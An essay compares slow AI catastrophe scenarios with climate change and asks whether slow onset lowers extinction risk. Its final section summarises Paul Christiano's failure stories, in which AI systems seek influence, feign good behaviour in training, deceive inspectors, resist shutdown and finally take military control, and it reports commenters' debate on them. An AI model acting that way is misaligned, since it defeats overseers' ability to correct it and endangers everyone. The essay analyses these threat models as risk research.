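# Slow AI catastrophe scenarios and the argument from speed of onset

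## What the argument from speed of onset claims

The argument from speed of onset holds that a danger that develops slowly is less likely to end in catastrophe than a sudden one, because society has time to respond. Climate change is the usual example. Many researchers expect warming to do enormous damage but think it very unlikely to cause human extinction, partly because its worst effects would take decades or centuries to arrive.

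Artificial intelligence (AI) disaster scenarios differ in speed. In the best-known ones, a machine far cleverer than its makers escapes their control within days or weeks. In others, companies and governments keep handing decisions to machines because their competitors are doing the same, until people can no longer take those decisions back. That could last decades. Anyone who thinks slowness makes climate change less likely to be fatal seems bound to think the same of these slow AI scenarios, unless another difference between the cases matters more than speed.

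### The terms

Extinction is the death of every human being, or of so many that the survivors cannot sustain themselves or have children. Even a disaster that kills nearly everyone may not meet this definition. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, pointed out in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a disease lethal to 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

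Existential catastrophe is a wider category than human extinction. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe as the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. A collapse from which civilisation never recovers would count, even if humanity survived.

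Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts hours to months, too short for institutions to react. People usually expect a fast takeoff to come from an intelligence explosion, in which an AI system improves its own intelligence, becomes better at improving itself, and repeats the cycle faster each time. A slow takeoff takes years or longer and has large economic effects before the most capable systems exist. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has given it a measurable definition in terms of economic growth.

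AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems that do not share human values govern the world. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), AI systems would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown before they could take over. The speed of takeoff can differ from the speed of takeover. For example, AI might improve gradually for twenty years and then seize power in an afternoon.

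### The argument in steps

The response window is the time between the first usable warning of a danger and the point after which action cannot prevent the worst outcome. The response lag is the time society takes to move from that warning to effective action.

1. A danger that people could in principle stop becomes a catastrophe only if their response fails.
2. Responding takes time: people have to notice the danger, agree on what to do, and do it.
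3. A danger that develops slowly leaves a longer response window.
4. The longer the window is compared with the response lag, the less likely the response is to fail.
5. So, of two dangers that are equally likely to arise, the slower one is less likely to end in catastrophe.
6. Some AI scenarios are slow in the way that climate change is slow.
7. So those scenarios deserve a similar reduction in their estimated probability.

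The reduction in step 7 is the discount for slow onset. Most of the argument's problems are in steps 3 and 4. "Slow" describes how the harm grows, but the window for action depends on when the warning comes and when it is too late to act, so a slow harm can have a short window. People may also fail to use a long window.

*Climate change*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, comes close to stating the argument outright. It says that "gradual problems in general seem easier to adapt to", and concludes that humanity would be more likely to recover from a climate catastrophe than from an all-out nuclear war. It applies the same reasoning to extreme heat, which would take decades to build up even in the worst case, and to rising seas, which would take centuries. A commenter on *Summary of John Halstead's book-length report*, a post about climate change as an existential risk,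 wrote that climate change could wipe out humanity only if it happened faster than any population anywhere could adapt or invent solutions.

Slowness is only part of the case that climate change is unlikely to cause extinction. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of warming severe enough to cause extinction directly at less than one in a million, and also argues that much of the land would stay habitable at 13°C of warming even if nobody adapted. That limit on the harm would hold even if the warming came overnight, so a slow AI catastrophe would not have a similar limit just because it was slow.

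With AI, the argument mostly appears in reverse, made by people who fear speed. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, contrast AI with "slow-moving existential risks" such as climate change, which allow some trial and error. With a superior intelligence, they warn, there might be only one chance. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* (2024) argues that AI may change technology and society very rapidly. People need time to notice problems, understand them and change course, so faster change leaves them less control. Events could move so quickly that human choices hardly matter, and a future that people have no part in choosing is likely to be bad for them. The comparison is with a driver, who needs distance to react as well as to brake, so even perfect brakes do not help if the obstacle appears too late. The same page quotes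 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on warning shots, which are early failures that reveal a danger. If highly capable systems follow soon after the first warning shots, researchers and policymakers have less time to absorb the evidence.

All this supports the view that too little time is dangerous, but it doesn't show that plenty of time is safe, because people may not use it. One of the counterarguments that AI Impacts lists applies to both claims. It is unclear that deliberate steering plays a large part in whether civilisations survive, and if it plays a small part, having more or less time to steer makes little difference.

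Some people who expect an AI catastrophe do not visibly discount slow scenarios. One expert quoted in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) wrote that extinction could come quickly, through a rogue AI, or gradually, as people lose their influence to machines. The expert gave one judgement covering both routes, that extinction could be more likely than not.

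### Hinton's comparison with climate change

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research on neural networks helped make present-day AI possible, compared the dangers of AI and climate change in an interview with Reuters. He had just left Google to speak freely. He called climate change a huge risk but said AI "might end up being more urgent". For climate change, he said, it was easy to recommend that people stop burning carbon, and "If you do that, eventually things will be okay" (fuller text in Carrier Management, 2023). For AI it was "not at all clear what you should do."

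Will Daniel (2023) reported the same remarks in *Fortune* under a headline that overstates them, *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat*. Hinton had made one point about urgency and another about remedies, but neither was about the size of the threat.

Urgency concerns how soon a danger arrives, which is separate from how fast it develops once it has begun. Hinton was describing urgency when he called the existential risk from AI "close enough that we ought to be working very hard right now". An asteroid due in 2100 would be a distant danger but a sudden one, while a transfer of decisions to machines that started this year could take forty years. An early date leaves less time to prepare, but it doesn't determine whether the danger can still be stopped partway through.

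The point about remedies does not depend on speed. Fifty years help people much less if they do not know what to do, although they can use some of that time to find out. Knowing the remedy also does not guarantee that people will apply it. Hinton called a pause in AI development "utterly unrealistic" because he thought China would not stop if the United States did, and countries that agree carbon is the problem face a similar difficulty in giving it up. His use of "eventually" also assumes that stopping late still works for climate change, which may not be true of AI.

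### What the discount changes in the probability

Economists use "discount" in a different sense, to mean reducing the value of future losses by a fixed percentage for every year of delay. At 4 percent a year, a loss of $1 million two centuries from now counts for about $390 today; at 1 percent, it counts for about $137,000. In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011), the economist Martin Weitzman complained that discounting trivialises even enormous harms if they are distant enough, and that almost any conclusion will follow from some choice of rate. Part of the rate may reflect pure time preference, which is caring less about a harm merely because it comes later. Weitzman thought this part should arguably be near zero when judging climate change.

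The discount for slow onset is compatible with a time preference of exactly zero. Someone can care as much about deaths in 2150 as about deaths tomorrow and still think the later deaths less likely, because people have longer to prevent them. In formal terms:

P(catastrophe) = P(danger arises) × P(response fails, given the response window)

The danger "arises" when a process begins that would end in catastrophe if nobody acted. The discount applies only to the second factor.

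To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a danger has a 20 percent chance of arising and would give society one year to respond, with a 50 percent chance of failure. The chance of catastrophe is 0.20 × 0.50, or 10 percent. If an equally likely danger gave society fifty years to respond, and the chance of failure were 5 percent, the chance of catastrophe would be 0.20 × 0.05, or 1 percent, so the slower onset would reduce the risk tenfold.

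A society does not need to be very competent to keep its chance of failure over fifty years down to 5 percent. If it has only a 6 percent chance of success in any one year, and each year's attempt is independent of the last, then all fifty attempts fail about 5 percent of the time. The case for trial and error relies on this arithmetic, but real attempts are seldom independent, since whatever blocked the first treaty will probably block the second.

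The comparison also holds fixed the first factor, the chance that a danger arises, but slow dangers may be more likely to arise than sudden ones. People stop doing things that hurt them immediately, but they can carry on for generations when the harm is delayed.

The formula is a shorter version of one in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020), which multiplies three probabilities: that a catastrophe occurs, that it then becomes global, and that it then kills everyone. These are the probabilities that three successive layers of defence fail: prevention, response and resilience. Resilience here mainly means that some people survive in remote places and rebuild. This matters a great deal against a pandemic but might not help at all against an AI takeover, which can be permanent even with billions of people alive. The two-factor version therefore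 counts everything people do after the danger arises as "response".

### Four questions

Slowness lowers the second factor only under certain conditions. Four questions test for them, and they apply to climate change as much as to any AI scenario:

1. Is the harm visible early?
2. Is a remedy known?
3. Does the ability to act survive while the harm grows?
4. Does late action still prevent the worst?

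A fifty-year process that nobody recognises until year 48 leaves at most two years to respond. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call a danger latent when many people contribute to it without knowing. Their examples are asbestos, which builders used widely before anyone realised that it made people ill, and fossil fuels, which people burned on a large scale for many decades before they understood the effect on the climate. Slowness is part of the problem in such cases, because a delayed or indirect harm is harder to trace to its cause. Slowness can also be a problem when people recognise the danger. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that people may be bad at dealing with problems that will not appear for generations.

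Hinton's remark about carbon raises the question of remedies. To use a remedy well, people also need a way to tell whether it is working. 80,000 Hours considers climate change unusually solvable for a global problem, partly because emissions provide a clear measure of success and people have long experience of which policies reduce them. Without such a measure, people may learn little from fifty years of trial and error.

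The third condition matters because some dangers damage a society's means of dealing with them. It is easy to overlook because the simple picture of a long window assumes that the society stays the same after the warning. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention threats that impede cooperation, and advise against keeping the plan for a power cut on a computer. 80,000 Hours expects climate change itself to reduce countries' ability to cooperate. Such damage can raise the risk considerably. If the society with a 6 percent chance of success each year sees that chance halve every five years as the harm grows, the probability that it fails for fifty years running rises from about 5 percent to about 62 percent. With a 20 percent chance that the danger arises, the risk of catastrophe is then about 12 percent, higher than the 10 percent for the danger that left only one year.

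Late action fails when a process has too much momentum to stop or has crossed an irreversible threshold. In Weitzman's example, warming of 10°C would probably take several centuries, but the heat building up in the oceans meanwhile could set off irreversible releases of methane from the seabed. The temperature would still be rising long after people had lost the chance to prevent it. An AI takeover could follow the same pattern. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory's reply to Vermeer's study, argues that conquerors seldom need to kill a population to control it. The bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, and a country of nine million surrendered. Once an AI system had that kind of control, extinction could follow "over any timespan", by whatever means were convenient. Extinction might then take centuries, but people could have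 prevented it only before they lost control.

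## Climate change and what decades of warming have bought

Researchers who estimate the chance that climate change will end humanity usually put it at one in a thousand or far less. Their estimates differ in how much they rely on warming being slow and how much on physical limits to warming.

### How carbon sets the response window

Warming depends mainly on how much carbon dioxide people have released in total. The gas leaves the air so slowly that, according to *Climate Change & Longtermism* (Halstead 2023), a report that nineteen experts reviewed, concentrations would take hundreds of thousands of years to return to natural levels unless people removed the carbon themselves. Cutting emissions slows the rise in concentrations, but they keep rising until emissions are almost zero.

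Halstead's figures allow a rough estimate of how much warming delay adds. He estimates that 200 billion tonnes of carbon would warm the planet by about 0.3°C. Before the Covid-19 pandemic, people emitted about 36 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, which contains just under 10 billion tonnes of carbon. Each year at that rate adds about 0.015°C, and each decade about 0.15°C, before counting other greenhouse gases.

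The response window for climate change has no single closing date. Keeping a tonne of carbon in the ground in 2050 prevents about as much eventual warming as keeping a tonne there today. But past emissions have lasting effects, so it can become too late to hold warming to 1.5°C while it is still possible to avoid 4°C. Some effects also keep growing long after the temperature has stabilized. Halstead estimates that, under current policy, sea level will most likely rise by 75 centimetres this century and by 10 metres over the next 10,000 years.

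### The extinction estimates

Most estimates separate direct risk, in which heat, flooding or failed harvests kill everyone, from indirect risk, in which climate change makes something else, such as nuclear war, more likely. 80,000 Hours puts the direct risk below one in a million and guesses that the indirect risk is at most a few orders of magnitude higher, around 1 in 10,000. An earlier version of its profile put the direct risk at 1 in 10,000 and the indirect risk at 1 in 1,000. Critics of that version objected that the size of one risk doesn't determine the size of the other, since a process that could never kill everyone by itself might still make war much more likely.

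Halstead built several models of the direct risk and struggled to get it above 1 in 100,000 over all time. His best guess for the indirect risk of existential catastrophe is also about 1 in 100,000, and he struggled to get it above 1 in 1,000. The most plausible path he found begins with damage to farming in poorer countries, which leads to civil conflict and then to war between states. He thinks climate change could add more to tension between India and Pakistan than to the rivalries of the United States with China and Russia, which have other causes. He warns that a model like this can create false precision, because researchers have published almost nothing on many of its inputs.

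The philosopher Toby Ord gave a higher figure in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change in the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000, the same as for nuclear war, according to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe within 100 years* (2020).

| Estimate | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, direct | Extinction | Under 1 in 1,000,000 |
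| 80,000 Hours, indirect | Contribution to other existential risks | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Halstead, direct | Extinction, over all time | Under 1 in 100,000 |
| Halstead, indirect | Existential catastrophe | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe within a century | About 1 in 1,000 |

The rows measure somewhat different things. Ord counts a permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction, which explains some of the gap but probably not a factor of a hundred.

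### What the low figures rest on

If all the warming arrived overnight, any reassurance that remained would have to come from physical limits.

Even if people burned all the fossil fuels they could recover, the warming would probably not kill everyone directly. Halstead estimates that recoverable fossil fuels contain between 1 and 3 trillion tonnes of carbon, where some earlier work had assumed 5 or even 10 trillion. Burning all of it would most likely warm the planet by 7°C, with a 1 in 6 chance of more than 9.5°C. The most obvious way warming could cause extinction is a runaway greenhouse effect, in which water vapour from the oceans traps heat and so evaporates more water. This may be how Venus lost its oceans. Halstead says this would take a carbon dioxide concentration of at least 3,000 parts per million. The concentration is now a little over 400, and 80,000 Hours calculates that burning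 3 trillion tonnes of carbon would raise it to about 2,000. The Earth has also been as much as 17°C hotter several times without a runaway greenhouse effect.

Food supply depends much more on how fast warming happens. 80,000 Hours expects farming to cope partly because large temperature rises would take decades or centuries, while yields keep improving. If the warming came overnight, farmers would have no time to move crops, breed new varieties or build irrigation, and the famine could be enormous. It still probably wouldn't kill everyone, so the direct estimate would hardly change. The indirect estimate would rise a good deal, because Halstead's path to war starts with failed harvests.

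Richards and colleagues (2023) came close to this thought experiment when they projected about 6 billion deaths from starvation by 2100 if warming reached 8 to 12°C or more. A commenter in *I think most climate scientists do not predict human extinction from warming* objected that the projection held land use and cropland area constant. That assumption removes much of the adaptation that slow warming would allow. Even 6 billion deaths would leave about 2 billion of the people now alive.

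Ord's figure has a different basis. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, he agreed that people could probably adapt to warming spread over decades. He had looked at models of up to 20°C of warming and found that large areas would stay habitable. He knew of no effect that could plausibly cause extinction or irrecoverable collapse, but he worried about a mechanism that nobody had thought of. He pointed out that people had nuclear weapons from 1945, but scientists did not describe nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause, until the early 1980s. He was also concerned about the rate of change. The planet has been hotter before, but it may never have warmed this quickly, and a change that gives a government decades to act can still be very fast for an ecosystem.

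Ord told the Los Angeles Review of Books that when he began the book, he expected to dismiss the runaway greenhouse effect immediately. He found good papers arguing that it could not happen, but he thought there was a limit to how much confidence one paper could justify, even one in *Nature*. Disagreement about that limit is probably the main reason the estimates differ. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that climate scientists have missed something important, and a 10 percent chance that it would prove fatal if they had. Those invented numbers give a risk of 1 in 1,000, however reassuring the models are. To reach Halstead's 1 in 100,000, the product of the two probabilities would have to be a hundred times smaller.

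Ord's caution is reasonable, but it would apply to any unprecedented change on this scale, and it is little help in deciding whether the right figure is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 50,000. Slow onset lowers this part of the risk only if the unknown mechanism would also be slow or at least give some warning.

### Tipping points

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system keeps changing on its own. If one exists, the time left to respond can be much shorter than decades of gradual warming make it seem, and people may learn where the threshold was only after crossing it.

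Two of the three tipping points that most concern Halstead are the breakup of clouds that shade the oceans and the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet. In some models, the clouds break up once carbon dioxide passes 1,200 parts per million, adding 8°C over years to decades on top of the 5°C of warming that would already have occurred. Halstead thinks this could plausibly kill hundreds of millions of people, but he finds it hard to construct a plausible future in which concentrations get that high, and many scientists consider the cloud model too simple. Collapse of the ice sheet would raise the sea by around 5 metres over a century.

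The remaining one is the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north. Meltwater and heat make the northern ocean less dense, which weakens the sinking that drives the currents. Halstead reproduces a chart from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, in which the chance of collapse is around 5 percent at 4°C of warming and nearly 50 percent at 8°C. He thinks these figures are probably too low because the models leave out some relevant processes. The currents would take several centuries to recover after emissions stopped.

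Ritchie and colleagues (2020), whose work Halstead discusses, calculated that losing the currents would cut the share of British land under crops from 32 percent to 7 percent, mainly because the country would become drier. With irrigation the share would rise to 38 percent, at a cost of more than £800 million a year. Britain could afford that, but poor countries that depend on the African and Indian monsoons, which would also weaken, would have far fewer ways to adapt.

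Tipping points may also set one another off. *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* describes early findings that abrupt changes in ecosystems often trigger others, and that larger and more complex ecosystems may collapse faster and more completely. Halstead replies that neither models nor the record of past climates supports the idea that warming of 2 to 4°C would start feedbacks that make the planet uninhabitable. This is a good answer to the claim that tipping points threaten extinction directly, but it is less reassuring about the danger of repeated monsoon failures in countries with nuclear weapons.

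### Cascades through society

The best-known call to take such possibilities seriously is *Climate Endgame* (2022), in which Luke Kemp and colleagues argued that scientists had dangerously neglected the worst climate scenarios, including worldwide collapse and eventual extinction. Beard and Kemp (2024) go further in *Existential Change*, arguing that people should ask how much climate change adds to the total risk in a particular kind of world, rather than whether it is an existential risk. Warming of 3°C might be manageable for rich, cooperative societies whose citizens trust their institutions, but catastrophic for a world already full of conflict, distrust and autonomous weapons.

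Beard and Kemp also doubt that researchers have studied severe warming enough. Studies of the text of IPCC reports found that warming of 3°C and above gets less attention than its likelihood warrants. Beard and Kemp blame this partly on the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, which drew research towards its targets of 1.5 and 2°C. They also think that years of attacks by the fossil-fuel industry have made climate scientists wary of seeming dramatic. If they are right, some of the confidence in low estimates comes from a shortage of studies.

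The usual reply is that if warming does only modest harm to food supplies and incomes, it is unclear what would start a cascade and push stable states into collapse. Halstead cites economic models in which 4°C of warming does damage equal to about 5 percent of world output, by which time average income has grown by several hundred percent. Critics answer that the damage looks small because the models omit war, mass migration and tipping points. Halstead accepts that the models leave these out. He also reports that a different method, based on how economies have responded to past weather, sometimes gives losses of around 25 percent, though he trusts it less.

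The reply works fairly well against the idea that moderate warming would cause an otherwise healthy world to collapse. It works less well against Beard and Kemp's example, because in a world that is already failing, warming would only have to add the final stress. But then it would be misleading to count the whole collapse as a climate risk. Halstead also notes that pandemics, AI and nuclear weapons have indirect effects, which he expects to be larger than those of climate change.

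### Technology before the worst warming

Another argument for a low estimate is that the most severe effects of warming would probably come after 2050, and perhaps after 2070. By then people may well have built machines with general human-level intelligence, or gained far greater control over biology and materials. Those technologies could cause a catastrophe before the climate does, or, if they go well, may make it cheap to remove carbon dioxide from the air. On this view, warming could destroy civilisation only if technology more or less stopped advancing.

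This argument relies almost entirely on slow onset, since it requires hardly any response to the climate itself. It lowers the estimate for climate change more than it lowers the total danger, because the bad outcome still happens but is counted under another risk. Even cheap carbon removal could not quickly restore an ice sheet or the Atlantic currents. A nuclear war or pandemic could also wipe out the technology while leaving the warming in place. Survivors would then have to rebuild in a harsher climate, and 80,000 Hours adds that they might lack the fossil fuels that earlier generations had burned. The argument is also hard to apply to AI, where the new technology is itself the source of the danger.

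### Twenty-five years from warning to treaty

The IPCC published its first report in 1990. Governments agreed on a framework treaty in 1992. In 1997 they adopted the Kyoto Protocol, which set emissions targets for rich countries, and in 2015 they adopted the Paris Agreement. If the Paris Agreement counts as the start of effective action, the response came twenty-five years after the first report.

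People have emitted more than half of all their carbon dioxide since 1990, according to Halstead, who puts total emissions from fossil fuels and cement up to 2017 at 1,580 billion tonnes. Half of that is 790 billion tonnes, which by his figures would cause roughly 0.3°C of warming.

Signing a treaty is also a lenient test of effective action. From 2000 to 2010, well after the first warning, global emissions grew by around 3 percent a year. That put the world slightly above the IPCC's highest scenario, which leads to about 5°C of warming by 2100, according to 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024). Growth then slowed. The policies in force in 2014 implied 3.9°C by the end of the century, and by October 2024 the projection had fallen to 2.7°C. If governments kept all their pledges, warming would be about 2.1°C.

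Projected warming fell by more than a degree in ten years, after two decades in which the response had achieved little. Stronger policy and cheaper technology both contributed. The price of lithium-ion batteries fell by 97 percent in thirty years, and electric cars went from 4 percent of new sales in 2020 to 18 percent three years later. Yearly spending on climate measures nearly doubled from about $640 billion in 2019/20 to $1.265 trillion, though the IPCC has called for three to six times the current level. Global emissions, however, had only begun to level off. If the response lag ends only when emissions fall, it had already passed thirty-four years.

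Almost four years after his book appeared, Ord lowered his assessment of climate risk in *The Precipice Revisited* for two reasons. People had cut emissions below what they would otherwise have been, and the world was heading for somewhere between the lower two of the four standard emissions pathways. Scientists had also used the decades of warning to narrow their estimate of climate sensitivity, the warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. For forty years the likely range had been 1.5 to 4.5°C, with about a 1 in 6 chance of something higher. The IPCC now gives a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and considers it 95 percent likely that the true value is below 5°C.

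Ord points out that only the cut in emissions reduced the danger, because the new evidence on climate sensitivity showed that the danger had been smaller all along. Both changes helped to remove the most extreme projections. In *Climate Shock* (2015), Weitzman and the economist Gernot Wagner had argued that the chance of more than 6°C was worryingly high. *Good news on climate change* later revisited that conclusion. Halstead says the chance of 6°C on current policy once seemed to be above 10 percent and is now well below 1 percent.

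A faster danger would have left no time for either change. But the main estimate barely moved in forty years of research, which shows that learning can be slow too, and people in 1990 could not have known that the answer would be reassuring.

### Extinction and damage

Warming can do great harm even if it is unlikely to cause human extinction. The World Health Organization projects 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050. The researcher Daniel Bressler, whose model 80,000 Hours cites, estimated 83 million extra deaths by 2100 if warming reached 4.1°C, and 9 million if people held it to 2.4°C. If the model is roughly right, holding warming to the lower level would prevent 74 million deaths, though neither outcome is close to extinction.

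Slow onset reduces damage, sometimes greatly. 80,000 Hours reports that a one-metre rise in sea level would displace around half a billion people if nobody adapted. The IPCC expects even a two-metre rise to displace only hundreds of thousands if people build flood defences and take similar measures. Tokyo has already faced a comparable change. The ground under the city sank by about four metres during the twentieth century, and people built defences as it sank.

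That kind of protection takes money as well as time. Halstead notes that the worst effects will fall on hot, poor countries, many of which have never had a long period of rising living standards. Fifty years of warning help a country much less if it is no richer at the end of them. The good news about temperature is also partly offset. A commenter on *The Precipice Revisited* pointed out that the IPCC now expects serious harm at lower temperatures than it did in 2014, about a degree lower for some kinds of harm, though the commenter had some doubts about the IPCC's chart.

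The slow onset of climate change therefore usefully reduces the damage we should expect from it, but doesn't eliminate that damage. We can lower our estimate of the risk of direct extinction much further, and could lower it nearly as far if the warming were fast.

### The four questions

The harm from climate change is mostly visible early. Governments had an authoritative warning in 1990, and more than half of all emissions to date have come since then. The exceptions are tipping points, whose exact thresholds nobody knows, and any unknown mechanisms of the kind Ord has in mind.

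The remedy for climate change is known, and it is the one Hinton named, which is to stop burning carbon. Beard and Kemp, who are among the sterner critics of low estimates, agree that the necessary technologies already exist, but they think the world lacks institutions that could spread them fairly and fast enough.

The ability to act on climate change has so far increased even as the harm has grown. Countries are richer than they were in 1990, clean energy is cheaper, and warming has not taken factories, laboratories or parliaments out of human control. Political will is less dependable. In a 2024 survey cited by 80,000 Hours, 89 percent of respondents wanted their governments to do more, but Americans in another study thought only about 40 percent of their fellow citizens supported climate policies, when the real figure was between 66 and 80 percent. A month before the 2024 presidential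 election, 80,000 Hours also warned that a victory for Donald Trump could stall some progress. He won, and ordered the United States out of the Paris Agreement on his first day back in office.

Even burning all the recoverable fossil fuel would probably leave survivors, so late action on climate change could still avoid human extinction, but it would not bring back a lost ice sheet or a drowned coast. Governments that acted very late might try to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Beard and Kemp think this would probably lower the risk in an average future but raise it in the worst ones. The particles would offset the warming without removing the carbon dioxide, so if a nuclear war stopped the spraying for long enough, decades of suppressed warming could arrive very quickly.

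## Slow takeoff in Paul Christiano's failure stories

By Christiano's definition, a slow AI takeoff could be over in five years, whereas governments took twenty-five years to get from the first IPCC report to the Paris Agreement.

### How slow "slow" is

In 2018 Christiano proposed a test for slow takeoff based on economic statistics. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He also expected an eight-year doubling before the first two-year one. He reasoned that someone will build very powerful AI before anyone builds incredibly powerful AI, and that the weaker AI might already raise economic growth to around 50 percent a year. He guessed that the two would arrive years apart, rather than months or decades.

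| Time for output to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 23 years (roughly the present rate) | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

AI Impacts presents this test alongside an older scale from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Christiano's slow takeoff would count as moderate on that scale.

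The change would be obvious for less than the full four years. In an example from the discussion of *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the LessWrong forum, AI can replace human workers completely and its output triples every year. The first one-year doubling of the economy then begins when AI produces as much as people do. If human output meanwhile grows by 3 percent a year, the whole economy grows by about 6, 11, 24 and 53 percent in the four years before that. It more than doubles over those years, so the takeoff counts as slow by Christiano's test. But 6 percent growth would look like an ordinary boom, and statisticians would report the 24 percent only at the end of the third year, one year before the doubling began.

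The imaginary society with a 6 percent chance of success each year had only a 5 percent chance of failing for fifty years in a row, but it would have a 78 percent chance of failing for four. On these invented numbers, a four-year period would remove almost all of the discount that climate change might get for being slow.

This may be too gloomy. People may get a usable warning, and act on it, before growth speeds up. AI might also shorten the response lag by helping people understand the problem and design remedies. But people could lose control of events well before growth takes off, in which case even four years would be too generous.

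### Getting what people can measure

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) tells two stories about how a slow takeoff could end badly. In both, people use AI throughout the economy but have not solved what he calls intent alignment, the problem of building systems that try to do what their makers want. He thinks faster progress makes the danger worse, but wrote that he would be scared "even if we have several years".

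In the story about measurement, machine learning tries a huge number of strategies and keeps the ones that score well, so it suits goals that people can measure quickly. Reducing reported crime, for example, is easier than reducing actual crime. Similarly, a campaign can test many messages to find out which one persuades Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't use the same method to help him work out whether he should, because there is no score for success at that.

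People would therefore give machines proxies, measurable stand-ins for what they care about. Pursuing a proxy would work well at first but later stop serving the real goal. Companies that use AI to raise profits would end up manipulating their customers and capturing their regulators. Police forces that use it to reduce complaints and make citizens feel safe would end up hiding their failures and suppressing complaints. Rich investors who want to improve the world would end up with advisers who are very good at convincing them that they have done so.

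For a while people notice these problems, choose better proxies and ban the worst abuses. As the economy becomes more complicated, the repairs become too difficult for people to work out, so they hand them to machines as well, which also rely on measurable proxies. Eventually the combined effect of millions of automated systems works against any large attempt at reform.

There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. Many people vaguely sense it, and populist movements demand change without knowing what to change. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Meanwhile, people are getting richer, and well-informed observers can reasonably disagree about whether the machines' goals are any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Human control weakens until people can no longer steer society, an outcome Christiano calls "going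 out with a whimper".

Several commenters thought the story described something familiar. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, asked whether it was a forecast or an account of current events. Tobias Baumann pointed out that human organisations also chase whatever is easy to measure, and that advanced AI might make this better or worse. Christiano accepted that AI would not necessarily be better at measurable goals than at other goals. He was describing what he thought was most likely to go wrong, given how machine learning worked at the time.

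Baumann's objection has some force, because societies have long lived with bad proxies and have usually limited the damage. The story ends in catastrophe only if the repairs stop working. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, somewhat expected people to avoid this outcome even without a special effort, because they could use increasingly capable AI to improve their own reasoning.

### Systems that acquire influence

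In the other story, some AI programs seek influence. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a program that is trying to gain influence will perform well because good performance earns it more responsibility. Its scores alone would not distinguish it from a program that simply does its job. Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking programs, but he thought it very plausible that it would do so by default. One reason for hope was that training changes programs gradually, so it might settle on well-behaved ones before any were sophisticated enough to benefit from pretending to be well-behaved.

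Once such programs exist, they are hard to remove. Giving more responsibility to systems that seem honest rewards them for seeming honest, whether or not they are. Inspectors can catch a deceptive program only while they understand more than it does. When AI becomes smarter than human inspectors, people have to automate the inspection, and the automated inspectors may also be deceptive.

Some failures are visible along the way. An automated company might take its customers' money and disappear, or a law-enforcement system might resist when officials try to shut it down. People understand the general danger, but they can't tell how large it is and precautions are expensive, so they wait for a clear warning. Christiano wrote that if engineers are good at fixing small failures, "we may not get any medium-sized warning shots at all".

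Eventually society depends so heavily on automated systems that it could not recover if many of them failed together. A system that had behaved well because it benefited from doing so might now gain more from a catastrophe. Christiano expected the catastrophe to begin at a vulnerable moment, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems fail and disrupt others, and frightened people make matters worse. People can rebuild after an ordinary disaster, but here the survivors share the world with powerful systems they cannot get rid of. Christiano calls this "going out with a bang". It could also happen without violence. Generals might issue an order, find that nothing obeys it, and then find that their emergency response depends on the same machines.

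Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, doubted that the systems would turn on humans together. Those with the most influence would have the most to lose, so they might police one another. He compared them to the world's leaders, who could do irreparable damage by all launching coups at once but are very unlikely to. Wei Dai replied that something similar happened in China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power without much coordination. Ngo thought systems would find it difficult to coordinate if each had about as much power as a company, and fairly easy if each had as much as a country.

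Ngo later reread the post and lowered his confidence in this scenario because it was vague. The post doesn't specify whether AI would have to control armies, or only electricity and water, before people lost the ability to recover. His complaint is fair, because Christiano's catastrophe differs from a very large industrial accident only in being irreversible.

### The exchange with Carl Shulman

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written widely on AI risk, thought the post would mislead readers about how its scenarios end. An article in *Vox* had concluded that the story about measurement ends with people irrelevant but not extinct. Shulman replied that in Christiano's scenarios AI systems end up with military force that even a united humanity could not defeat.

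Christiano agreed that he had described the end state badly. He had concentrated on an earlier period because he thought people could still change the outcome then, and that it would be far too late by the time robot armies were killing people. He also thought engineers could probably build systems that avoided obvious killing for quite a long time, even if those systems had the wrong goals in subtler ways.

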